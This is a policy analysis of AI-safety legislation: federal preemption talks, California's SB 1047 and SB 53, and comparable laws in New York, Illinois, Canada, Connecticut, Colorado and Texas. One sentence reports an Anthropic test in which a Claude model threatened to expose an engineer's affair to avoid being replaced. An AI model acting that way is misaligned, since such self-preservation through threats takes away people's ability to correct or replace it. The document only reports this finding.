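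Their draft would create a duty of care, requiring developers to aim to prevent catastrophic risks when designing their products. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in court. The draft would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had not agreed how strong the blocking power should be or who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts on testing.

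This is much closer to a classic logroll than the FRONTIER Act is, since each side would have to accept something it has strongly resisted. Thune and Cruz could also do more than Obernolte and Trahan to bring a deal to a vote. But a compromise on any one part could weaken support for the others. If Republicans weakened the blocking power, for example, Democrats would have less reason to accept preemption.

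On 16 September, twenty organisations wrote to the Senate's leaders about the framework. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they asked for mandatory standards set by government, mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to go further. They said Congress "should not eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards".

Public Knowledge and Encode AI both signed the letter. Public Knowledge also supports the FRONTIER Act, even though the bill would not meet the letter's third demand, because it would bar states from adding stricter audit or reporting duties for catastrophic risk. Groups often ask for more than they would settle for, so a negotiator who took the letter literally might give up on a deal that some of its signatories would support.

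### Why the trade is hard to make

The gains and losses from these trades fall on different groups. Under the Great American AI Act, groups worried about catastrophic risk would have gained federal audits, while child-safety groups would have risked losing state laws with nothing in return. The Blackburn package had roughly the opposite problem. Bullock points out that child-safety laws have politically powerful supporters, so it makes little sense to preempt them in return for frontier safety rules.

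Negotiators could try to compensate everyone by joining the two packages, but they would also have to deal with the free-speech groups that oppose KOSA and the House Republicans who reject its duty of care. Narrowing the preemption is simpler because it removes the loss that would otherwise need compensation.

**Preemption would block more than the current state laws.** The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois are fairly modest, and a federal law could easily match them. But their supporters meant to build on them. A three-year preemption would also stop whatever states might have passed in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when models will be more capable and stricter rules may be easier to pass. Nobody can say what those laws would contain, so it is hard to agree on a fair trade for them.

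Republicans also have reasons to protect state power. Thune warned that many senators were concerned about "not trampling state's rights", and their votes would matter for any preemption bill.

A temporary freeze on state laws may outlast its term. Once companies have built their compliance around one federal law, they will lobby Congress to extend the freeze. Bullock worries instead that Congress might leave a good but inadequate framework from 2026 in place indefinitely, because federal laws are so much harder to pass than state laws.

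An expiry date offers some protection, because the freeze on state AI laws ends unless Congress extends it, and Congress often fails to act. The June draft would also have renewed a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats. Long-term renewal of that law had stalled, partly because of unrelated objections to a federal cybersecurity agency, and an extension of the freeze could stall too. The clause in the FRONTIER Act is permanent, so Congress would have to pass a new law to undo it.

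**Preemption is easier to enforce than safety rules.** A company facing a preempted state law can ask a court to block it. Federal safety rules work only if an agency writes regulations, licenses auditors and brings cases against violators. The Commerce Department would do much of this, and Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been sceptical of concerns about AI safety. Supporters of safety rules would be certain to lose state laws, but the federal rules they got in return would depend on this administration and later ones to enforce them.

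Under the June draft, a developer could have hired an auditor, handed over its records and then ignored the auditor's advice, with no clear penalty. The FRONTIER Act would require an auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk to refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary could still decide to do nothing.

The FRONTIER Act partly answers this worry by letting state attorneys general opt in, receive auditors' reports and sue the largest developers for breaking the audit rules. They could then act when the federal government would not. But if the federal government brought its own case over the same violation, the state's case would have to stop while the federal case was pending.

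**Waiting looked attractive to Democrats.** In June, Zweifel-Keegan suggested that Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer would prefer to wait until after the midterms, when Democrats expected to have more bargaining power. Democrats then won both chambers. In the earlier formula for a reluctant voter, this raised p, the chance of getting safety rules later without preemption, so Democrats had less reason to accept preemption in December.

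A safety bill is not certain to become law in 2027, because Trump can veto it and Democrats won't have the two-thirds majorities needed to override him by themselves. Some Republicans who want preemption will therefore keep some bargaining power. But they will no longer control which bills reach the floor, so they have a reason to accept a narrow deal before January.

### The case for making it anyway

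Supporters of a federal law say that developers should have one set of rules. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors in both parties make this argument in Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), where Representative Scott Peters, a Democrat, contrasts uniform standards with a "fifty-state patchwork". For frontier safety, the patchwork is small so far, since only three states have passed such laws and the texts are similar. But New York and California set different deadlines for reporting the same accident, and tracking both does little for safety.

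A stronger argument is that the federal government can impose rules that states can't impose well. Audits are the best example. Under the Illinois law, developers choose and pay their own auditors, who must follow accepted standards and show "demonstrated competence". Bullock expects auditors to compete for clients by being lenient, and the law gives Illinois no explicit power to write more detailed rules. A federal agency could license auditors, check where their money comes from and revoke the licences of those that miss serious problems.

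Disclosure has a similar weakness. Elon Musk's company xAI satisfies California's law with a safety framework that Bullock calls "barebones", and the state has no realistic way to demand a better one. New York's financial regulator can write some rules under the RAISE Act, but it may face practical and constitutional limits in regulating software companies based in California. The Commerce Department could set a national minimum standard for these frameworks.

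Agencies also need years to hire experts and learn how to regulate a new industry. Bullock argues that if AI becomes a serious national security problem within a decade, or even within two years, the federal government will have to handle it and should start preparing now. On this view, even a weakly enforced law has some value, because a later administration could enforce it properly. That is a fair reply to the worry about Lutnick, but only if the preemption is narrow. Broad preemption would remove the states' protections while federal enforcement was weak.

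Finally, without a law, the government may keep improvising. When the administration decided in June to restrict Anthropic's model, it used powers that Congress had designed for other purposes. Developers, safety groups and Congress all have some interest in replacing this approach with a procedure that courts can review.

These arguments support a federal law, but they support preemption only if a federal law can't pass without it or if having two sets of rules does real harm. Bullock would accept a one-to-one exchange, in which federal audit, disclosure and reporting rules replace only state rules on the same subjects. He thinks most of the AI safety community would support such a bill or stay neutral. The FRONTIER Act comes close to this exchange.

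### Could the safety rules pass without preemption?

The day Trahan released the updated FRONTIER summary, three other House members released a rival proposal that did not offer federal preemption in exchange for safety rules. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes their SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks and incident reports, impose civil penalties and create an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling", so states could add stronger rules.

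One of the bill's three sponsors, Celeste Maloy of Utah, is a Republican, and she said it would leave room for states to set their own safeguards. So at least one Republican does not require preemption in exchange for her support. But one Republican sponsor is far from a veto-proof majority, and in November the proposal was still only an outline, which had not yet faced the opposition that a full text attracts.

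Leaving preemption out of a bill doesn't guarantee that Congress will pass it. The Kids Online Safety Act won 91 Senate votes in 2024 with no preemption attached and still failed to become law. The Great American AI Act included the text of a bill to give the government's AI testing centre a permanent legal basis. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) calls that bill a longstanding bipartisan measure. Even measures with broad support can go years without passing because Congress has little time for separate bills. Packages are therefore more useful in Congress than in a state legislature that passes many bills each session.

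Obernolte has also worked with Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, on the American Leadership in AI Act, which avoids the problem by combining more than 20 proposals with bipartisan support. Even if it passed quickly, that would not show that leaving out contested measures helps safety rules pass, because the sponsors chose proposals that were easy to accept. The SAFE AI Act will be a better test if its sponsors introduce it in the new Congress. It addresses many of the same issues as the FRONTIER Act but has no preemption, so comparing the two bills' progress should show how many Republican votes preemption adds.

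## Did bundling sink SB 1047, and did SB 53 pass because it was narrower?

Bundling probably helped sink S.B. 1047, because opposition to its most disputed parts also defeated parts that almost nobody had criticised. But Governor Gavin Newsom gave a different reason for his veto, and much more than the text had changed by the time he signed S.B. 53 a year later. S.B. 53 was also a package. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, dropped the most contested measures and kept the others together.

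### What S.B. 1047 combined

S.B. 1047 applied to AI models that used more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Committee staff summarised the arguments about it in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), written in April, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), written in June. The version that reached Newsom, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), had ten main parts:

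| Part | What the final bill required | Who argued about it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety protocol | Write, follow and publish a protocol, and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm | Trade groups called the duties vague and impractical |
| Release ban | Don't use or release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of such harm | The Assembly committee made the wording firmer |
| Shutdown | Be able to stop training and every copy the developer controls | The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) and open-source developers objected |
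| Outside audits | Hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 | The Future of Life Institute asked for them |
| Incident reports | Tell the attorney general within 72 hours | No specific objection in June |
| Liability and enforcement | Face lawsuits from the attorney general, with penalties tied to the cost of training | CalChamber objected |
| Customer checks | Computing providers identify customers who could train a covered model | No specific objection in June |
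| Whistleblower protection | Don't silence or punish employees and contractors who report dangers | No specific objection in June |
| State board | Nine members approve changes to the computing thresholds | The Assembly committee proposed a board in June |
| CalCompute | The state plans a public computing cluster for research, if it finds the money | The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, praised it while opposing the bill |

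The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio endorsed SB 1047 as a whole. So did its three sponsors, the advocacy groups Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, would have supported it with amendments.

CalChamber's main complaint about liability was that developers might have to pay for uses they could not control. It wanted users who intended harm to be responsible instead. Under the bill, a developer that took reasonable care would have met its duty, so the bill did not impose strict liability. CalChamber made a similar argument about the shutdown requirement, since developers can't switch off copies of a model that other people have downloaded. The Assembly committee responded by limiting the requirement to modified versions that the developer controlled.

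The lack of specific objections to the other parts is only weak evidence that companies accepted them. In 2025 the trade associations CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association wrote a joint letter about S.B. 53, which had no shutdown duty or liability for harm. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), they now objected to the whistleblower rules, the deadline for incident reports and a maximum fine of $1 million. Lobbyists concentrate on what worries them most, so a measure can look agreed because the same bill contains something they oppose more.

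### The amendments and the votes

The Assembly committee's amendments in June made the bill stricter in some ways. They required outside audits, which the Future of Life Institute had requested in April, arguing that large companies "should not be grading their own homework". They also removed an exemption for developers who could show before training that a model would not be dangerous. CalChamber had called the exemption useless because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet.

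Later amendments, mostly in August, went the other way. Consumer Watchdog's *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor* reported that they followed suggestions from Anthropic. Between the June text and the final one, legislators:

- replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take reasonable care
- abolished a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and kept only its board
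- stopped requiring an auditor's certificate before release, though they moved the first audits forward from 2028 to 2026
- exempted companies that spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning (further training of an existing model)
- based penalties on the cost of computing power, where the June text had counted all development costs except labour
- deleted rules on how developers and computing providers priced access to their services

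These changes won over few opponents. Anthropic, which had asked for amendments in July, told Newsom on 21 August that the new version's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but it did not endorse the bill. OpenAI remained opposed and argued for federal rules instead. Also on 21 August, CalChamber's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy/Industry, Study Concludes* (2024) publicised an analysis predicting that the bill would cause much of California's AI industry to close or leave and create substantial uncertainty about liability.

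The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, including votes members added after the initial count, and the Senate approved the amended text the next day by 30 to 9, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, an encyclopedia article on the bill. Opposition in the Senate had grown from one vote in May to nine, even though the final bill was softer than the June version, probably because lobbying became much more intense over the summer. The bill might have lost more votes without the amendments. Its Assembly majority was also six votes short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

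### What Newsom objected to

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to which models the bill covered. He argued that a threshold based on cost and computing power would miss smaller, specialised models that might be just as dangerous, and so give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to basic functions as well as high-risk ones, regardless of how people used a model. Finally, he wanted rules based on an empirical study of where AI capabilities were heading.

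In his veto message, Newsom did not criticise the bill's provisions on audits, shutdown, liability or customer checks. He wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols and that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". He also accepted that California might need to act without Congress. If the message gave all his reasons, dropping the contested duties would not have saved the bill.

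Newsom's stated objection to S.B. 1047 probably doesn't fully explain his veto, because it also applies to S.B. 53, which he signed. S.B. 53 uses the same computing threshold and adds one for revenue. A well-funded start-up with little revenue would have faced every duty in S.B. 1047 but faces only light ones under S.B. 53. S.B. 53 also doesn't distinguish between high-risk and basic uses. CalChamber and its allies opposed S.B. 53 with the same argument Newsom had made against S.B. 1047, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with a powerful model.

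His objections also conflicted with each other. Covering smaller models would have affected more companies, and the bill's opponents were already warning about harm to start-ups. In TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*, Wiener similarly complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for doing too little and for going too far.

A more generous reading is that Newsom objected to imposing heavy duties on developers based only on a model's size. Size may be a good enough reason to make a company publish its safety plans, but a poor one to make it liable or ban a release. If so, which models the bill covered and what it required of their developers were parts of the same problem. This reading fits his veto of SB 1047 and his signing of SB 53 better than his stated objection does, though a public message can't show how much lobbying influenced him.

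California governors can strike only spending items from a bill, so Newsom had to sign or veto SB 1047 as a whole. His veto also stopped incident reporting, whistleblower protection and CalCompute, a public computing cluster. In *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024), Economic Security California Action complained about the loss of both the safety rules and CalCompute.

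In the 30 days before the veto, Newsom had signed, by his count, "over a dozen" bills on specific, known AI risks. California Compute, an unofficial site about the cluster, puts the number at 17. He said the AI bills legislators sent him that year covered election disinformation, deepfakes, privacy, critical infrastructure and disruption to jobs.

These signatures show he was willing to regulate AI, but they are a poor test of bundling. Most of the bills dealt with harms people could already see and did not require frontier developers to prepare for catastrophes. A better test would have been a separate bill on incident reporting or whistleblowers at frontier companies, but legislators did not send him one that year.

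### How S.B. 53 differed

Wiener started again in early 2025 with whistleblower protection and CalCompute, the least disputed parts of S.B. 1047. The Senate passed that version by 37 votes to 0. Amendments expanded the bill in July, and it shrank again in September. *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (Bennett, 2025) reviews the July amendments.

| Part | S.B. 1047, final | S.B. 53, early 2025 | S.B. 53, July 2025 | S.B. 53, signed |
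|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety protocol | Publish and follow one, and take reasonable care | No | Publish one | Publish and follow one |
| Release ban | Yes | No | No | No |
| Shutdown | Yes | No | No | No |
| Outside audits | From 2026 | No | From 2030 | Only disclose any outside evaluation |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | No | Within 15 days | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk |
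| Maximum penalty for safety violations | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | None | $10 million | $1 million |
| Customer checks | Yes | No | No | No |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Yes | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on safety risks |
| Changing who is covered | State agency, with the board's approval | Not applicable | Attorney general | Legislature, on a state department's advice |
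| CalCompute | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The September amendments also raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million. They barred cities and counties from passing their own rules on frontier models, which was a concession to developers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said legislators made these changes to address opponents' concerns.

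S.B. 53 does more than cut provisions from S.B. 1047. It makes large developers publish a report on each new model and send California summaries of the risks from models they use internally. A company can also be fined for breaking its own published framework even if nobody is hurt, whereas S.B. 1047 reserved its largest penalties for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

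S.B. 53, the version that was signed, still combines safety frameworks, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and a computing cluster in one bill. If bundling alone had been the problem, S.B. 53 should have had trouble passing too. The two California bills are therefore better evidence about removing contested measures than about splitting up a package.

### The same cuts in New York

New York's RAISE Act also lost its audit requirement, during months of negotiations in which industry had heavy influence, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Other parts changed too, according to CSIS and the California committee's comparison of the two states' bills:

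| Part | Earlier text of RAISE | After amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Models and developers covered | Models above 10²⁶ operations that cost over $100 million, and some cheaper models derived from larger ones | Models above 10²⁶ operations, from developers with at least $500 million in revenue |
| Outside audits | Required | Only disclose whether the developer used one |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at risk |
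| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| What counts as a catastrophe | At least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, with loss of control added as a cause |

The last row shows that some of the amendments strengthened New York's text by bringing it closer to California's, which was stronger on a few points.

Governor Kathy Hochul could get these changes without vetoing the bill. New York governors often sign a bill after legislative leaders promise to amend it in the next session, an arrangement called a chapter amendment. Newsom could have signed S.B. 1047 and asked for a follow-up bill, as California governors sometimes do, but the session had ended and he had no guarantee that legislators would pass one. A broad bill is therefore less risky for its sponsor if the governor can reliably get parts of it removed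 after it passes, because the sponsor loses the contested parts but keeps the rest.

### Other explanations for S.B. 53's success

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for a report on frontier AI policy. Its leaders were Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Jennifer Chayes of UC Berkeley, and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had publicly opposed SB 1047. Their final report, in June 2025, recommended openness about safety practices, incident reporting, stronger whistleblower protection and independent evaluation of models. Wiener then presented SB 53 as a way to carry out the recommendations, which must have made the bill harder for Newsom to reject.

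The legislators did not follow the report closely, though. They removed audits despite its emphasis on independent evaluation, and they used a revenue threshold even though it warned against general thresholds based on a developer's size. CalChamber and its allies quoted that warning in opposing the bill. The report probably helped more by giving Newsom a reason to sign some frontier AI law than by settling what the law should contain.

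**Company positions.** Anthropic supported S.B. 53 and contrasted it with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year. It pointed out that the new bill would formalise what Anthropic and other leading developers already did. The Assembly committee listed 21 groups as opposed, or opposed unless amended, in June 2024, and 9 in September 2025. CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association moved from outright opposition to asking for amendments, while the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group remained opposed.

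The Civil Justice Association of California, which campaigns against expanding liability, was missing from the 2025 list, as one would expect if it had opposed SB 1047 because of the liability rules. Several other missing groups, such as an association of title insurers, had little obvious connection with frontier AI and had probably joined CalChamber's coalition.

The committee warned that some groups might not have updated their positions since the early September amendments. The drop from 21 to 9 may therefore mostly reflect the differences between S.B. 1047 and the July version of S.B. 53, which still had audits. That would suggest that liability, shutdown and the release ban caused more of the opposition than audits did. A milder bill was one of the main reasons for the companies' new positions, so those positions are not really a rival explanation.

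AI models improved a great deal between SB 1047 and SB 53, and more evidence of worrying behaviour emerged. The committee's 2025 analysis cites a test by Anthropic in which a Claude model threatened to reveal an engineer's affair after being told that the engineer was about to replace it. Such findings may have persuaded some legislators that the state had to act, but they don't explain why legislators then made the bill weaker.

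**The fight over federal preemption.** The larger version of S.B. 53 appeared a week after the US Senate struck the proposed ban on state AI laws. The ban would have made the bill much less useful. But no such ban existed in 2024 either, so its defeat can't by itself explain why S.B. 53 did better than S.B. 1047. The dispute may still have helped by making state action seem more urgent. Anthropic wrote that AI advances "won't wait for consensus in Washington". Legislators also reduced the risk of duplicate rules by letting a state agency designate equivalent federal standards that would satisfy the incident-reporting duty.

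SB 53's narrower content is probably the most important reason it passed, since it explains both the weaker opposition and Newsom's willingness to sign a bill with a similar threshold. Hochul's insistence on similar cuts slightly supports this, but the two states' laws are not independent cases. The expert report probably mattered too, and we can't separate its effect from that of the narrower content based on the sequence of events.

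It is also unclear how much narrowing was necessary. The July version of S.B. 53, with audits from 2030 and penalties of up to $10 million, had passed the Assembly committee 10 to 0. Legislators had passed S.B. 1047 comfortably too, so the September cuts were probably meant more to satisfy Newsom and the companies than to win votes. Newsom might have signed the July version, in which case the legislators dropped the audits unnecessarily.

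The agreed parts came back quickly. If Wiener had filed incident reporting and whistleblower protection separately in 2024, Newsom might have signed them a year earlier. That delay is the clearest harm from including them in S.B. 1047, but it is fairly small compared with losing them for good. In the earlier formula for the sponsor's choice, the agreed measures had a good chance of passing after the package failed, so trying a broad bill was less reckless than it looks from the veto alone.

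### What supporters of a stronger law lost

S.B. 53 left out the parts that mattered most to people who thought developers needed binding limits. It sets no standard for a developer's safety framework, so a company can comply by following a weak one. S.B. 1047 would have required reasonable care regardless of what the company had written in its framework, and would have banned companies from releasing a model that remained unreasonably dangerous.

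The possible penalties for a disaster are also much smaller under SB 53. Under SB 1047, a developer that trained a model with $1 billion of computing power could have been fined up to $100 million for a first violation that caused deaths. Under SB 53, the maximum is $1 million per violation. The developer may still owe damages under other laws, but the fine itself is tiny for a company with billions in revenue.

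The incident-reporting rule also became much weaker, though it was among the less disputed parts. S.B. 1047 would have required developers to report any theft of a model's weights that clearly increased the risk of catastrophe. S.B. 53 requires a report only if the theft results in death or injury. It applies the same condition when a developer loses control of a model, although developers must also report some cases in which a model deceives them and seriously raises the risk of catastrophe. Reporting systems are most useful for near misses, and S.B. 53 leaves out many of them.

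The September amendments also removed whistleblower protection for contractors. The committee noted that this excluded auditors and the outside testers companies hire to find dangerous behaviour, who are among the people most likely to discover a problem.

Supporters of S.B. 53 can reply that a disclosure law was better than another veto. They can also argue, as Anthropic did in its letter, that the law makes it harder for companies to abandon safety practices under competitive pressure. Whether the trade was worthwhile depends mostly on how much disclosure changes companies' behaviour and how soon states add what California left out.

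In July 2026, Illinois added a requirement for annual outside audits, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes as a significant step beyond California's S.B. 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act. The rest of the Illinois law closely follows those two, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and the law also stops local governments from regulating AI.

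The Illinois audit is narrower than the one in S.B. 1047. Illinois auditors check whether a company follows its own published framework, while California's would also have checked compliance with the duty of reasonable care and the release ban. The Illinois audits also start later, in January 2028 according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), while the first audits under S.B. 1047 would have begun in 2026.

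The bill passed the Illinois Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to the blog anintent (2026), which attributes the figures to NBC News. These margins show that a frontier AI bill can pass easily even if it requires audits. But Illinois acted after two other states had adopted most of the same text, and after Anthropic's Mythos model had made politicians more worried about frontier AI. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights notes that Anthropic and OpenAI did not join the fierce industry lobbying against the bill. A sponsor in another state may not have those advantages.

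Liability has not returned in the same way. The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois all enforce their rules with fines, and none restores S.B. 1047's duty to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm.

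## What happened to broad AI bills in other legislatures?

Broad AI bills became law in South Korea, Colorado, Texas and Connecticut and failed in Canada, while the British government kept postponing its own. Most of the successful sponsors softened the contested duties before the final vote, but Colorado's legislators passed theirs intact, then repealed them before they took effect. The number of subjects in a bill doesn't explain the different outcomes, since Connecticut's successful bill covered more subjects than the versions that failed.

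### Did the AI part hold back Canada's privacy reform?

In June 2022 the Canadian government introduced Bill C-27, which would have enacted three laws at once. openparliament.ca, which republishes parliamentary records, describes them in *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* (2022). Part 1 would have replaced the privacy law for businesses. Part 2 would have created a tribunal to hear appeals from the Privacy Commissioner's decisions and impose penalties. Part 3, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, would have made companies reduce the risks of harm and biased output from "high-impact" AI systems. The government had already tried to pass the first two parts in 2020 as Bill C-11, which died when an election was called.

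The New Democrats, a smaller opposition party, asked the Speaker for a separate vote on Part 3, which covered AI. The House of Commons' Standing Order 69.1 lets the Speaker divide the vote on a government bill that links unrelated matters. The government replied that privacy was the common theme of all three parts. In November 2022, the Speaker accepted that the parts shared a broad theme. But the only cross-reference between Part 3 and the rest was a shared definition of personal information, so the Speaker ordered two votes at second reading, the stage when the House approves a bill in principle (openparliament.ca, 2022).

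These votes gave members a chance to strike the AI part. On 24 April 2023 they approved Parts 1 and 2 by 205 votes to 109, according to the journal of the House of Commons of Canada, and Part 3, the AI part, by 203 to 112. Only Conservatives opposed Part 3, according to openparliament.ca. The AI part was barely more contested than the privacy part that day. But second reading mainly sends a bill to committee, so a party could vote yes and still want major changes.

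The ruling allowed separate votes on parts of the bill, but the committee still had to study them together. Brian Masse, a New Democrat, complained that members were "stuck with having a separate vote on artificial intelligence" when three bills might have moved faster. According to openparliament.ca, the Conservatives later proposed dividing C-27 into three bills, and the governing Liberals called the proposal a filibuster.

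Parliament of Canada's *C-27* (2022) lists 34 committee meetings on the bill, from September 2023 to September 2024. At early meetings, opposition members demanded the full wording of amendments that the government had promised. IT World Canada's *Opposition still demands full wording of planned federal privacy, AI laws* quotes the Canadian Chamber of Commerce as observing that five of the eight proposed amendments concerned the AI part. The Chamber wanted to split the bill because businesses supported quick privacy reform. The committee held 21 meetings before it began reviewing the text clause by clause in April 2024, and the AI part must have taken up a good share of them.

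But the committee then got stuck on the privacy tribunal before it reached the AI part. Opposition members feared the tribunal would delay enforcement and weaken the Privacy Commissioner. They could outvote the Liberals on the committee, but only once debate ended. In openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #136 for Industry, Science and Technology*, the record of the last meeting on the bill, Masse said the government side had been delaying. Ryan Turnbull, a Liberal, denied this was a filibuster but agreed the committee was at an impasse. Masse wanted to save the privacy work and doubted there was time to pass the AI part even if Parliament lasted its full term.

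On 6 January 2025 the prorogation of Parliament ended the session and killed the whole bill.

Without the AI part, the committee would probably have reached the tribunal months earlier and had more time to settle the dispute. That is the best argument that bundling hurt privacy reform, and the law firm Gowling WLG (2025) describes a "pervasive sense" that it did. However, the tribunal dispute had nothing to do with AI, and neither side had given way. The bill also had to pass the Senate. From late September 2024 a separate dispute over government documents took up most of the House's time, so the bill might have stalled even if it had left committee that autumn. C-11 had also died, without an AI part. The AI part probably made failure more likely, but the immediate obstacle was the tribunal, and both halves of the bill died when the session ended.

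The government separated the subjects in its next attempt, Bill C-36, a privacy bill introduced on 15 June 2026, 17 months after C-27 died. DLA Piper (2026) describes it as narrower and more focused. It contains neither the AI act nor the tribunal, so quick passage would not show which of the two had been the problem. It also creates a new dispute, because a new commission would take over the Privacy Commissioner's authority over businesses, according to Gowling WLG. Splitting the package has not yet produced a quick privacy law. The House had not begun second reading by late July (Parliament of Canada, *C-36*, 2026), and Geist (2026), in *The Law Bytes Podcast, Episode 280*, listed privacy reform and AI regulation among the subjects under debate in Parliament in late October.

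### Connecticut's bill got broader and lighter

In Connecticut, a broad AI bill failed twice, mainly because the governor objected to it. State Senator James Maroney, a Democrat, sponsored versions of Senate Bill 2 in 2024 and 2025. Both versions combined duties for companies that make or use high-risk AI systems with popular measures to combat sexual deepfakes and support AI training. The Senate passed the bill each year, but Governor Ned Lamont, also a Democrat, threatened to veto it each time, and the House never voted on either version. Hartford Business Journal's *What are the new AI laws in Connecticut?* reports that Lamont feared the 2025 bill would damage the state's technology sector.

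The popular parts passed in 2025 anyway. Legislators made deepfake revenge porn a crime and funded AI education. Most of that year's AI measures went into the budget, a must-pass bill. The duties on businesses, including a requirement to disclose publicly how they used AI, did not pass. The main effect of the package's failure on the agreed measures was a delay of about a year, as in California after the veto of S.B. 1047.

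In 2026 Maroney succeeded with a larger package, Senate Bill 5. Connecticut Governor's Office's *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (2026) describes a law that combines limits on social media for children, AI rules and workforce training. According to Ropes & Gray (2026), its AI rules cover:

- automated tools for hiring and other employment decisions
- consumer chatbots
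- frontier developers
- the origin of AI-generated content

The bill passed the House 131 to 17 and the Senate 32 to 4, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Connecticut Passes Bipartisan AI Regulation Bill* (2026).

Although the bill covered more subjects, it required less of businesses. Employers must disclose their use of AI in employment decisions but need not assess its risks or set up internal controls, according to a law firm alert (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026). The law also omits the term "algorithmic discrimination", which had caused problems in other states. Its duties apply only to systems that employers deploy from October 2027.

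Lamont helped write the 2026 bill, which removed the veto threat that had stopped the earlier ones. That probably mattered more than adding child safety, since Maroney had always had the votes in the Senate. Child safety may still have made the bill easier for Lamont to support. The bill introduced the lighter duties and the popular additions together, so we can't tell from the result how much each contributed.

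### Colorado passed the contested duties and then repealed them

Colorado passed a broad AI act in 2024 covering systems used in important decisions about jobs, housing, health care and similar matters. It required companies that build or use these systems to take reasonable care to prevent them from causing unlawful discrimination. It also required annual impact assessments and notices to the people affected. Governor Jared Polis signed it despite "reservations", according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy advocacy group.

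Polis and other leaders began calling for changes almost immediately. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) recounts that several competing revisions failed before legislators made a last-minute change to delay the law's start from February to June 2026. Polis set up a working group in October 2025, and the legislature adopted the group's March 2026 proposal almost word for word. Polis signed it on 14 May.

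Colorado's new law drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Companies must still disclose their use of AI and keep records, and the attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation. These rules start on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays them (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

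The 2024 act therefore passed as a package but never took effect. Its backers lost the contested duties, and the public had to wait eleven months longer than planned for the disclosure rules. This resembles the earlier three-voter example, in which a majority accepts liability to get incident reporting and later votes to repeal the liability.

Outside pressure also played a part. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points to a federal lawsuit against the original act, industry criticism and a Trump administration order against state AI laws. The attorney general confirmed that he would not enforce the original act while the new law was pending. But Polis wanted changes in 2024, before the order existed, so federal pressure better explains how the revision ended than why it began.

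### Texas made its cuts first

Texas legislators never voted on their broadest AI bill. Representative Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican, filed a draft in December 2024 that resembled Colorado's act and required reasonable care and impact assessments for high-risk systems. In March 2025 he replaced it with a much narrower bill, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June.

The act bans certain deliberate misuses of AI, such as developing a system to encourage self-harm or discriminate unlawfully. A company whose hiring software discriminates by accident does not break this ban. The act also creates an advisory council and a sandbox programme, which lets companies test AI systems with some rules suspended. It took effect on 1 January 2026.

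Texas therefore had a working law a year before Colorado's replacement was due to take effect, but that doesn't prove Capriglione's approach was better. Colorado's law still makes private companies tell people when AI influences important decisions about them, while the Texas disclosure duties mostly apply to government agencies and health care providers. Colorado's legislators may have ended up with more by passing the stronger act first than they would have with a cautious first draft. The states' politics also differ, and Texas would probably have chosen the lighter law anyway.

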